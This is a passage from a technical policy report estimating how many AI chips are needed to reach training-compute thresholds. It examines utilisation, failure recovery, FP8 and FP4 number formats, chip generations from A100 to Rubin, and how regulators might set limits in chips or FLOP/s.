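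When the batch grows with the cluster, training achieves nearly the same share of the chips' rated speed. Patel and Nishball found 54.5% for Llama 3 70B on 64 H100s and 53.7% on about 2,000. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) reports that the total speed of ByteDance's later system for mixture-of-experts models grew almost in proportion to the number of chips between 480 and 1,440. Beyond some batch size, the model learns less from each token, so developers can't keep enlarging the batch, and very large clusters fall somewhere between the fixed-batch and growing-batch cases. Losing four percentage points when a cluster quadruples changes the chip count much less than the choice between a dense and a mixture-of-experts model.

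Faster chips also tend to have lower utilisation. *MegaScale-MoE* tested one model on several types of chip and found that MFU fell as the chips' computing speed rose, which it attributes to memory bandwidth growing more slowly. In Nvidia's benchmarks of Qwen3, moving from H100 to GB200 lowered MFU by only about two percentage points. The GB200's fast links join 72 chips instead of 8, which offsets part of the loss by letting experts exchange tokens without leaving the rack. Once that communication bottleneck is gone, the main limit is the CPUs, which can't send instructions to the AI chips fast enough.

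New hardware is also hard to train on in its first year. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had completed a large training run on GB200 racks, whose internal cabling was unreliable. By November 2026, Reflection had pretrained Beam on 6,144 GB300 chips.

### Failures and restarts

MFU normally covers only the time when training is running. A chip count also has to allow for the time when it isn't.

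Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* takes its failure rate from Meta's Llama 3.1 run, in which 16,384 H100s had 419 failures in 54 days, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a single H100 would fail about once every six years, but a cluster of 16,384 would have a failure every three hours and a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Since the chips work in step, one failure can stop the whole run.

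Developers limit the damage by saving the state of the model at intervals, called checkpointing, and restarting from the last save. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after each failure. Epoch AI expresses the trade-off as

share of time lost = c/t + gλt/2

where c is the time a save takes, t the time between saves, g the number of chips and λ the failure rate per chip. The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work lost to failures, which on average happen halfway between two saves. The loss is smallest when t = √(2c/gλ). For Meta's run, with saves of about 2.4 seconds, the best interval is four minutes and the loss is 2.1% of the time, equivalent to about one point of MFU.

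At the best interval between saves, the loss grows with the square root of the number of chips. With the same saving time, 100,000 H100s would lose about 5%. If each chip instead copied its state into the memory of other chips, a save could take about a third of a second, and the loss would fall to about 2%. Epoch AI concludes that failures won't limit the size of training runs, even with millions of chips.

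However, the formula leaves out restart time. Beam's pretraining had 103 recoveries in 21.9 days, or about one per 30,000 chip-hours from all causes, including software faults and power cuts. The median time to the first new training step was 9.7 minutes, and it took another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of normal speed. A cluster of 100,000 H100s with restarts like these would usually fail again before it had recovered. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore depends on developers making recovery much faster, with spare servers ready to take over at once.

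Reflection also measured goodput, the share of total time spent on training steps that it kept. Goodput was 77% over the full run, partly because the company used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days. It was 92% over the last fifth of the steps, after engineers had fixed several problems. ByteDance kept effective training time above 90% for several weeks on more than 10,000 chips.

The chip formula should use MFU multiplied by goodput as its utilisation. For Beam that is 18% × 77%, or about 14%. Counting operations gives nearly the same answer. Training 23.4 billion active parameters on 23.8 trillion tokens takes 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 13% of what 6,144 chips could have done at their peak rate in 21.9 days. Both figures overstate utilisation for the building as a whole, because the racks held 6,912 chips and Reflection used only 64 of the 72 in each rack for the main job.

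### A range for planning

For pretraining in BF16, 20% to 50% of the chip's rated speed over the whole run is a defensible range. The upper end is roughly ByteDance's 55% multiplied by a goodput of 90%. Erben and colleagues' typical range goes up to 60%, but no large run in the table reached that. The lower end suits a very sparse mixture-of-experts model. Beam, one such model, achieved less than 20%, but it would have reached 17–19% if its goodput had been as high throughout as in its last few days.

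In a 90-day run, the range changes the number of chips needed for 10^26 FLOP as follows:

| Utilisation over the whole run | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82,400 | 26,000 | 11,400 |
| 40% (reference case) | 103,000 | 32,500 | 14,300 |
| 30% | 137,000 | 43,300 | 19,100 |
| 20% | 206,000 | 65,000 | 28,600 |

The reference case of 40% is a fair value for a well-run dense model. For a mixture-of-experts model, 25–30% is more realistic.

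The right share of rated speed to assume also depends on the purpose. A regulator who wants a reporting rule to cover every cluster able to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days should assume a skilled developer and apply the rule from 26,000 H100s or fewer. An analyst estimating what a developer has already trained should use the middle of the range. For example, 32,500 H100s training a mixture-of-experts model for 90 days at 25–30% of rated speed would perform 6–7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the European threshold but short of the American one.

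## How does the number format change the chip count?

The chip counts so far assume that developers train in BF16, the 16-bit format of the reference case. The H100 can also multiply 8-bit numbers, and Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, can multiply 4-bit ones. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's peak rate. Every operation counts equally toward a training threshold, however many bits it handles, so developers can reach the same threshold with fewer chips by using a narrower format.

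### What the formats store

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, some give the exponent, which sets the number's size, and the rest give its digits. BF16 has 8 exponent bits and 7 digit bits, enough for a very wide range of sizes but only two or three significant decimal digits. FP8 has two versions, one with 4 exponent bits and 3 digit bits and one with 5 and 2. FP4 has 2 exponent bits and 1 digit bit, so it can store only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

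A 4-bit number can take so few values that it would be useless without a scale factor. In Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, every 16 neighbouring numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, according to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia's report on its first long 4-bit training run. If the largest number in a group is 12, the scale factor is 2 and the chip stores 12 as 6. A 5.4 in the same group becomes 2.7, which rounds to 3 and becomes 6 when multiplied by the scale factor. A 0.4 becomes 0.2, which rounds to zero. Including the scale factors, each number takes up about 4.5 bits. MXFP4, a competing format, rounds more coarsely because 32 numbers share each scale factor, which must be a power of two.

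### Peak rates, with and without sparsity

The same wires can carry twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit numbers, and circuits that multiply shorter numbers take up less space. The H100's tensor cores do twice as many multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle in FP8 as in BF16, which raises the chip's peak rate from 989 to 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* gives the GB200's peak rate as twice as high in FP8 as in BF16, and four times as high in FP4. On the later GB300, the FP4 peak is six times the BF16 peak.

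The H100's BF16 rate with sparsity is also 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, so that number without a label could refer to either BF16 or FP8. Tübingen ML Cloud's copy of the data sheet lists an FP8 rate of 3,958 trillion, again with sparsity.

The table shows how many chips are needed to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% MFU. The last column shows the incorrect count you get if you use the sparse rate. The B200's rates for narrower formats follow from the GB200's ratios.

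| Chip and format | Dense peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Peak with sparsity | Chips for 10^26 | False count from sparse peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, BF16 | 989 | 1,979 | 32,500 | 16,300 |
| H100, FP8 | 1,979 | 3,958 | 16,300 | 8,120 |
| B200, BF16 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 14,300 | 7,140 |
| B200, FP8 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 7,140 | 3,570 |
| B200, FP4 | 9,000 | 18,000 | 3,570 | 1,790 |

Mistaking a sparse rate for a dense one changes the chip count by the same factor as using the FP8 rate for a BF16 run. Making both mistakes for a BF16 run on H100s gives a quarter of the correct count.

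A developer could in principle train with sparsity. For that case, Erben and colleagues advise counting only the operations on nonzero parameters and using "the according peak FLOP performance" in the hardware formula. If that means the sparse rate, the two pieces of advice are inconsistent, because the sparse rate includes the multiplications that the chip skips. The dense rate would give the right total.

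### Why some steps stay in wider formats

Training changes each parameter many thousands of times, by a tiny amount each time. The next number after 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.008, so adding 0.003 to 1 in BF16 gives 1, and the change is lost. Developers therefore keep a master copy of the parameters in 32 bits and add each change to that copy. Only the inputs to the large matrix multiplications are in a narrower format such as BF16, and the tensor cores add up the products in a wider one.

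*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how lost corrections destabilized Nvidia's training of a large model in NVFP4. To speed up communication, engineers had begun adding up the corrections for the model's output layer in BF16. The part of the model that predicts tokens further ahead contributed only very small corrections to that layer, and BF16 lost them. About 8 trillion tokens into the run, the loss started to climb. The engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and restored the 32-bit sums, and training became stable again.

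Training in 4 bits needs more exceptions. Nvidia's recipe keeps about 15% of the network in BF16, mostly the last layers, along with the core of the attention mechanism and several smaller components. It also rounds corrections at random, with 2.7 becoming 3 seven times in ten and 2 otherwise, so the errors cancel on average. Better rounding does not remove the need for the BF16 layers. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov et al., 2026) found that even with its improved recipe, training an 8-billion-parameter model broke down after 300 billion tokens when every layer was in 4 bits.

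### Why the real gain is smaller

Narrow formats speed up matrix multiplication but not most of the other work. Matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the running time for Llama 3 405B. If FP8 halves that part of a BF16 run, the whole run takes 0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 2 = 65% of the original time, which is a speed-up of 1.5 compared with the factor of 2 on the data sheet. FP4 at four times the BF16 rate would give a speed-up of 2.1, or 1.8 if 15% of the matrix work stays in BF16. For a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V3, which spends less than half its time on matrix multiplication, FP4 would give a speed-up of at most about 1.6.

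These estimates leave out two effects. Narrower numbers move faster through memory and between chips, but the chip has to spend time converting its inputs and calculating their scale factors. Nvidia's *GEMM Speedups Across Precisions*, a guide to its benchmarking tool, therefore reports one speed-up for the multiplication alone and another that includes the conversion. Both speed-ups depend on the size of the model's matrices.

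Measured speeds are in line with the estimates. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* trained an 8-billion-parameter model in several formats on the same type of Blackwell chip. Each chip processed 18,800 tokens per second in BF16, 27,600 with Nvidia's standard NVFP4 software (1.5 times as fast), and 37,900 with the fastest custom-written software (2.0 times as fast). The chip's peak speed in FP4 is at least four times its peak speed in BF16.

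If large models gain as much, reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 9,700 B200s with the standard software or 7,100 with the custom software, compared with 14,300 in BF16 and the 3,570 listed in the table. Training a dense model in FP8 on H100s would take about 21,100 chips at the estimated speed-up of 1.5, compared with 16,300 at equal utilisation.

### Does training in fewer bits work?

Reaching 10^26 operations sooner doesn't help a developer if the number format makes the model worse. To check whether it does, researchers usually train the same model on the same text in two formats and compare the final loss.

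FP8 has largely passed this test. DeepSeek trained V3 in FP8 and reported that in smaller trial runs the loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss. In September 2025, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* described FP8 training as widely adopted and used an FP8 run as the baseline for judging FP4.

The evidence on FP4 is newer. The table also includes *Full-Stack FP4* (2026), which extended 4-bit arithmetic to attention and to the optimizer, the software that turns corrections into parameter changes.

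| Source | Model | Training tokens | Compared with | Extra loss from FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12B | 10 trillion | FP8 | Under 1% for most of the run, just above 1.5% at the end |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550B, 55B active | 20 trillion | BF16, on short branches | Under 0.4% on average |
| *Full-Stack FP4* | 3B | 64 billion | BF16 | 0.84% |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8B | 160 billion | BF16 | 0.87% to 2.11% |
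| Agrusa and colleagues | 8B | 1 trillion | BF16 | Under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30B, 3B active | 1 trillion | BF16 | Under 0.81% |

The gaps are small but real, since the final losses differed by less than 0.1% when Agrusa and colleagues repeated the same 4-bit run three times. The effect on a model's abilities is harder to detect. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter 4-bit model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the same model trained in FP8. On coding it averaged 56.7% against 59.5%, a difference Nvidia suspects is noise in the tests.

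The shorter runs in the table deserve less weight. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of 4-bit recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. The 8-billion-parameter model that broke down would have passed a test of 200 billion tokens.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* is the most important result, because Nvidia believed it was the largest successful 4-bit run to date. The run took about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, calculated as 6 × active parameters × tokens, which is two-thirds of the European threshold and a fifteenth of the American one. To test the effect of the format, Nvidia copied the model at three points in the run, trained each copy for another 74 billion tokens in BF16, and compared the loss with the main run's. Training a second model entirely in BF16 would have been very expensive, so Nvidia didn't do it. The copies had already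 trained on trillions of tokens in 4 bits, so the comparison can't show how good a model trained in BF16 from the start would have been.

The run became unstable a second time, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching to BF16 did not help, so 4-bit arithmetic was probably not the immediate cause. Nvidia never found the cause and ended the run early, at 20 trillion tokens.

Scaling laws can help estimate whether the gap would widen at 10^26 FLOP. In *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 124 billion parameters at the Chinese company Ant Group. In their fit, the gap between FP4 and BF16 shrinks as compute grows but doesn't vanish. They attribute part of the gap to FP4's uneven spacing. Numbers between 1.75 and 2.5 all round to 2, so they shrink by 0.125 on average, and the shrinkage compounds from layer to layer. Evenly spaced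 4-bit values avoid this and gave a smaller loss gap in their tests.

Recipes are still improving. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), which trained models of up to 7 billion parameters, cut the gap to 0.59%, from 0.94% with Nvidia's 2025 recipe. A regulator could reasonably assume that a skilled developer can reach 10^26 FLOP mostly in FP4, although no published run has done it.

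### One run, two utilisation figures

Readers can interpret an MFU figure only if they know which number format its peak rate is for. Suppose a developer trains a dense model on H100s in FP8 and gets the estimated speed-up of 1.5 over the reference case. Each chip then does about 609 trillion useful FLOP/s, which is an MFU of 62% if measured against the BF16 peak and 31% if measured against the FP8 peak.

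Multiplying 62% by the BF16 peak rate, or 31% by the FP8 peak rate, gives the right training compute. Multiplying 62% by the FP8 peak doubles the answer, and multiplying 31% by the BF16 peak halves it. Both errors exceed the 30% margin the European Commission allows.

*Format-Aware Fusion* reports that one of its 4-bit runs reached 86.3% of the BF16 peak, which is at most about 22% of the chip's FP4 peak. In a test by Pedersen and colleagues, an H100 that did nothing but multiply BF16 matrices reached only about 74% of its rated peak, so a training run that reports a higher percentage has probably used a narrower format than the one whose peak it is compared against.

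Reported cluster sizes can also have a number format built in. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) measures companies' computing capacity in H100-equivalents, based on each chip's 8-bit rate, with 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100. An analyst who converts such a count back to FLOP/s at that rate has to use an FP8 utilisation figure. The reference case's utilisation of 40% of the BF16 peak would be too high for most FP8 runs.

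If the format changes during a run, Erben and colleagues advise developers to calculate each phase separately, using the peak rate of that phase's format. Nvidia, for example, suggests finishing 4-bit runs in BF16 to recover some of the lost quality. When jobs in different formats share a chip, nobody can measure each job's utilisation, so Erben and colleagues would apply the narrowest format's peak rate to all of them and accept that the result may be too high.

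A regulator who assumed FP4 for a BF16 run of 10^26 FLOP on B200s, and kept the 40% MFU, would overestimate the compute as 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Assuming the narrowest format is safe only with a utilisation figure from real runs in that format, which for FP4 is closer to 20%.

### Should a 4-bit operation count in full?

US export controls rate chips by Total Processing Performance, which is the dense peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If a chip's score differs between formats, the highest score applies. The H100 scores about 15,800 in both 16-bit (989 × 16) and 8-bit (1,979 × 8) formats, and the B200 scores 36,000 in BF16, FP8 and FP4. But the GB300 scores one and a half times as high in FP4 as in BF16, because its FP4 rate is six times its BF16 rate.

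A training threshold could work the same way, with an FP8 operation counted as half a BF16 operation and an FP4 operation as a quarter. At equal utilisation, 32,500 H100s would then reach the 10^26 threshold in 90 days in either BF16 or FP8. An inspector could work out how many chips a threshold requires without knowing the number format, which is visible only in the developer's software and logs.

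Cost is another argument for counting operations in narrow formats at less than full weight. Narrow formats make each operation cheaper, so if every operation counts in full, more developers can afford 10^26 FLOP as training moves from BF16 to FP4. Erben and colleagues lean towards a discount in one special case, BitNet, a design that stores each parameter in a single bit and replaces most multiplications with additions. Based on its energy savings, they suggest that the 6 in the operation-counting formula could fall to as little as 0.16. A model with 500 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens would then count as 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26, which is below even the European threshold of 10^25.

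For ordinary number formats, however, Erben and colleagues recommend counting all operations equally, because models trained with the same number of operations are almost equally capable whatever the format. This is hard to reconcile with the BitNet figure, which measures energy rather than operations.

The FP4 results allow a rough estimate of how much a 4-bit operation is worth. In the scaling law that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues fitted in 2020, loss falls with compute raised to the power 0.05, so closing a 0.4% gap in loss takes about 8% more compute and closing a 1% gap takes about 22% more. On that basis, an FP4 operation is worth 80–90% of a BF16 operation. The true value is probably lower, because later scaling laws include a minimum loss that training cannot remove, which means each further improvement takes more compute. But with a gap of under 0.4%, as in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*,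 a weight of one quarter would still be much too low. It would let a developer train a model with four times as many operations as the threshold was meant to allow, with little reduction in quality.

Counting all operations equally, whatever their number format, is therefore better for a threshold used as a proxy for capability. Weighting operations by bit width makes more sense for export controls, because regulators have to rate a chip before anyone knows which format its buyer will use.

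The evenly spaced values that Zhao and colleagues recommend can be written as 4-bit floating-point numbers or as 4-bit integers, with nearly the same effect on training. The EU's article, unlike the American texts, leaves out integer operations, so a developer might argue that a run in 4-bit integers performs hardly any operations that count.

With equal counting, anyone setting a limit on chips has to allow for the narrowest format that works. To cover a skilled developer who gets a 1.5-fold speed-up by training in FP8, a reporting rule has to start at about 17,000 H100s instead of 26,000. For B200s, the twofold gain from the custom FP4 software would lower the starting point from 11,400 to about 5,700.

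## How does each chip generation change the count?

Newer chips are faster even in the same number format, so the reference case takes about seven times as many A100s as B200s. Nvidia's Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is 1.8 times as fast as the B200 in BF16 and 3.9 times as fast in FP8. An outsider who knows that a training run used Rubin chips, but not which format it used, can be wrong about the chip count by more than a factor of four.

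### The specifications

"Chip" usually means a package, which holds memory and one or more pieces of silicon called dies. The A100 and H100 have one die that does the arithmetic, and the B200, B300 and Rubin have two. Each row of the table covers a whole package. The rates are dense, in trillion FLOP/s, and a dash means that the chip lacks the format or its maker publishes no figure.

| Chip | Compute dies | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (W) |
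|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 1 | 312 | – | – | 80 | 2.0 | 400 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 80 | 3.35 | 700 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 141 | 4.8 | 700 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1 | 148 | 296 | – | 96 | 4.0 | 400 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 180 | 8.0 | 1,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 288 | 8.0 | up to 1,400 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 | 19.2 | 1,800–2,300 |
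| Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 2 | 2,307 | 4,614 | – | 192 | 7.4 | – |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2 | 667 | 1,299 | – | 96 | 2.9 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2 | 752 | – | – | 128 | 3.2 | – |

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. The H20 is a slower version that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls, though it still has fast memory.

Rubin's figures are the least settled. Nvidia's preliminary figure for memory bandwidth was 22 TB/s, but its current specification lists 19.2 TB/s. It also lists an FP4 rate of 50,000 trillion FLOP/s for inference (running a finished model), but that figure assumes sparsity. Nvidia doesn't list the chip's power, so the range in the table comes from AgentWiki, a weaker source. The lower end looks more likely for large sites, because Nvidia's design for a 100-megawatt data centre holds 40,000 Rubins, which leaves 2,500 watts for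 each chip and its supporting equipment.

### The counts

In the reference case, these rates give the following numbers of chips for 10^26 FLOP:

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 103,000 | – |
| H100 or H200 | 32,500 | 16,300 |
| H20 | 217,000 | 109,000 |
| B200 or B300 | 14,300 | 7,140 |
| Rubin | 8,040 | 1,840 |
| TPU v7 | 13,900 | 6,970 |
| Trainium2 | 48,200 | 24,700 |
| Ascend 910C | 42,800 | – |

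A developer needs 27 times as many H20s as Rubins in BF16, and 59 times as many in FP8. Nvidia puts 72 Rubins in a rack, so 1,840 of them would fit in 26 racks. The FP8 column is based on training at 40% of the FP8 peak, but real runs usually fall short of that.

### Where the speed came from

The H100 is 3.2 times as fast as the A100 in BF16. Nvidia attributes the gain to more processor blocks, higher clock speeds and tensor cores that do twice as much work per block in the same format. The H100 has 132 blocks, 1.22 times the A100's 108. Doubling the work per block brings the gain to 2.4, and the higher clock speed provides the remaining factor of 1.3. The H100 also has 80 billion transistors, while the A100 has 54 billion according to a presentation from ALCF (2021), a US supercomputing centre. The H100 uses 700 watts and the A100 uses 400. In FP8, which the A100 doesn't support, the H100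 is 6.3 times as fast as the A100 is in BF16.

The B200 is 2.3 times as fast as the H100 in BF16, mostly because it has two dies instead of one. Each die is only 14% faster than an H100. Introl's *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and B300* lists the B200's power as 1,000 watts, 43% more than the H100's. Blackwell also added FP4, which runs at twice the FP8 rate.

A training run in BF16 or FP8 takes as many B300s as B200s, because Nvidia raised only the FP4 rate, by half, and added memory. It also removed most of the circuits for whole-number arithmetic. According to Nvidia, a board of eight B200s can do 72,000 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second with sparsity, and a board of eight B300s 3,000 trillion. Rubin's integer rate is similarly low. A developer who hoped to avoid the EU's threshold by training in 8-bit integers would therefore need older chips or another maker's.

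Rubin still has two compute dies, each about as large as a chip factory can print in one piece. A finer manufacturing process raised the transistor count from 208 billion to 336 billion, a figure given in Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The next table compares each step's gain in speed with the added silicon and power.

| Step | BF16 rate | FP8 rate | Transistors | Power |
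|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | × 3.2 | new | × 1.5 | × 1.75 |
| H100 to B200 | × 2.3 | × 2.3 | × 2.6 | × 1.4 |
| B200 to Rubin | × 1.8 | × 3.9 | × 1.6 | × 1.8 to 2.3 |

Rubin's BF16 speed has grown about as much as its transistor count and no more than its power draw. Nvidia used much of the new silicon to speed up lower-precision formats. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, finds the same pattern when it compares Rubin with the slightly faster version of Blackwell used in GB200 systems. Rubin is about 1.6 times as fast in 16-bit formats and 3.5 times as fast in FP8 and FP4.

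The peak rate rises 56-fold from the A100 in BF16 to Rubin in FP8. Faster chips account for a factor of 12.8 at constant format, and moving to FP8 accounts for a further factor of 4.4. Since the A100 came out in 2020, the peak rate has grown about 1.5-fold a year at constant format and has nearly doubled every year when the change of format is included.

### What Rubin's FP8 rate is worth

The FP8 rate is twice the BF16 rate on the H100, B200 and Ironwood, and 4.4 times the BF16 rate on Rubin. A training run on Rubin won't speed up by 4.4 times, because FP8 speeds up only the matrix multiplication. If that takes 70% of the time in a BF16 run, as it does for Llama 3 405B, the FP8 run would take 0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 4.4 = 46% of the original time, a speed-up of about 2.2. The FP8 count would then be about 3,700 Rubins, twice the number in the table. The same reasoning gives 21,100 H100s and 9,300 B200s.

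This estimate assumes that the 70% share also holds on Rubin, but nobody has published evidence for that. Faster memory could shorten the rest of the work. But from the B200 to Rubin, FP8 speed increased more than memory bandwidth. To run at full FP8 speed, a B200 must perform about 560 operations for each number it reads from memory, and a Rubin about 910. Matrices large enough for the B200 may therefore be too small for Rubin.

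Nvidia projects that Rubin can train a mixture-of-experts model with a quarter as many chips as the GB200. Its example is a model with 10 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens in a month. A fourfold gain is larger than the increase in peak rate in any number format, so part of it would have to come from memory, links or software. Nvidia doesn't state the format or the number of active parameters. Training on 100 trillion tokens would pass 10^26 FLOP with 167 billion active parameters, less than 2% of the total.

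A regulator should treat a manufacturer's projection as weak evidence. But it is a reason to think that fewer than 3,700 Rubins might be enough, especially since the chip's FP4 rate is twice its FP8 rate.

### Chips from other makers

The conversion works for any accelerator with a known dense rate. Google's Ironwood is almost exactly as fast as a B200 in both BF16 and FP8, so a run needs nearly the same number of either chip. Amazon's Trainium2 is about two-thirds as fast as an H100, but Epoch AI estimates that about 700,000 were running at the end of 2025 at a single Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic. If all of them trained one model in the reference case, they would perform about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

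Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two dies to reach about three-quarters of an H100's BF16 rate. It has no FP8 circuits, so a developer can't halve the chip count by switching to FP8. Its successor, the Ascend 950, adds FP8 at about 1,000 trillion FLOP/s, according to Huawei. In the reference case, 10^26 FLOP would take about 32,200 Ascend 950s in FP8, almost the same as the number of H100s in BF16.

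The 40% utilisation is less certain for these chips. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that a model built for one chip may not run well on another without changes, and that slow memory can keep a chip far below its advertised rate. Google has trained its own models on TPUs for years, and PaLM reached 46% utilisation on an older TPU generation. There is less public data on large training runs on Trainium and Ascend chips.

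### H100-equivalents

Analysts often count different chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate by the H100's. Epoch AI uses 8-bit peak rates, so the Blackwell chip in a GB200 system counts as 2.53 H100s and a Trainium2 as 0.66.

Until Rubin, the choice between BF16 and 8-bit rates made almost no difference to the comparison, because chips that supported both ran about twice as fast in 8 bits. The table also compares each newer chip's FP4 rate with the H100's fastest floating-point rate, which is FP8.

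| Chip | BF16 | 8-bit | FP4 against the H100's FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | – |
| Trainium2 | 0.67 | 0.66 | – |
| B200 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| B300 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| Rubin | 4.0 | 8.8 | 17.7 |

Suppose a company has 100,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's convention. These could be 100,000 H100s, which perform 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in the reference case, or about 11,300 Rubins, which perform 1.4 × 10^26 in BF16. An analyst who doesn't know which chips the company has could be off by a factor of 2.2.

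H100-equivalents also don't account for memory. The H20 counts as 0.15 H100s, but it reads its memory faster than an H100 does. When a model generates text, chips repeatedly read its parameters from memory and do little arithmetic on each one, so an H20 can match or beat an H100 at generating text. A country with many H20s has little capacity for pretraining, but it has more capacity to run models than it would with the number of H100s those chips count as.

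H100-equivalents also don't account for the links between chips. The GB200 has fast links across 72 chips, which make it better suited to mixture-of-experts models than the same number of H100-equivalents in 8-chip servers.

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index to correct for this. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as their FLOP/s. The index uses the GB300 as its unit instead of the H100, according to *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026). *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by the new index, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

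Peak FLOP/s is still the better measure for a pretraining threshold, because the law sets the threshold in operations and pretraining consists largely of matrix multiplication. Nvidia projects that the B300 board will deliver up to 11 times the previous generation's performance in inference but only 2.6 times in training, which is close to the 2.3-fold increase in FP8 rate per chip. The inference index matters when a developer uses much of its training compute to generate text, as in reinforcement learning.

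Some policy proposals already rely on H100-equivalents. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how much of their computing they use to make models more capable. A company would log the hours and type of every chip, convert them into a single unit such as H100-equivalent hours, and publish the conversion ratios. Publishing the ratios is sensible, but outsiders would also need the hours for each type of chip to redo the sum in another format.

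### A rule written as a number of chips

The same number of chips provides more training compute with each generation. Suppose a government sets a limit of 32,500 chips because that many H100s reach 10^26 FLOP in the reference case. The same number of B200s would reach 2.3 × 10^26 and the same number of Rubins 4 × 10^26, all in BF16. With the estimated FP8 speed-up, the Rubins would reach 8.8 × 10^26, close to the 10^27 scale of the largest runs.

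Clusters like this are already on order. Nvidia is working with the company Noetra on a national AI data centre in Japan with 27,500 Rubins. That is below the limit of 32,500 chips, but the cluster could perform 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days in BF16, or about 7.4 × 10^26 in FP8.

The number of chips needed can change quickly even within one maker's products. Epoch AI's *Publications* page summarises an estimate that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The total computing power of those shipments was also estimated to have doubled, because the newer chips were more powerful. A registry that recorded only the number of chips would have missed part of the increase in computing power.

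The rule would also have to define a chip. Nvidia's specification lists 12 pieces of silicon in one Rubin package, including the memory, and the company sells Rubins in pairs on a board it calls a Superchip. A comparison by Sun (2025) lists a planned version, Rubin Ultra, with four compute dies per package. If the rule counted packages, putting four dies in each instead of two would halve the count for a cluster with the same amount of silicon.

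Regulators can avoid most of these problems by setting the limit in FLOP/s. In BF16, the reference case needs a total dense peak of 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, whether it comes from 103,000 A100s or 8,040 Rubins. Regulators still have to specify the number format, because those 8,040 Rubins would perform about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP if the developer trained in FP8.

A limit meant to catch FP8 training shows the effect of that choice. The estimated 21,100 H100s have a total peak of 2.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s in BF16 and 4.2 × 10^19 in FP8. A limit set at the BF16 figure would allow about 5,200 Rubins, enough for 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, while one set at the FP8 figure would allow about 2,400, fewer than the estimated 3,700 needed for 10^26. A limit of 21,100 chips of any type would let a developer with Rubins reach 5.7 × 10^26. The FP8 limit is safer than the BF16 one for a regulator who wants to miss nothing, but it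 would also mean inspecting some Rubin clusters that would need more than 90 days to reach the threshold.

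## How do reinforcement learning and synthetic data change the count?

The chip counts so far are for training runs that use only pretraining. Developers now also use many chips for reinforcement learning, where most of the chips generate text and perform far fewer operations per hour than in pretraining. A model that reaches 10^26 FLOP partly through reinforcement learning therefore needs more chips, or more time, than the earlier tables show.

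### What the chips do

Each round of reinforcement learning generates rollouts (the model's attempts at a set of tasks), scores them with a program or another model, and updates the model's parameters. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) typically used 48 mathematics problems per update, with 16 rollouts per problem.

Scoring usually takes little time because a scoring model only has to read the finished text in a single forward pass (*Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation*, 2025). Generation takes most of the time. It accounted for about 70% of each step in *RollPacker*'s tests on 32 chips (2025) and for 84% to 91% in *History Rhymes* (2025).

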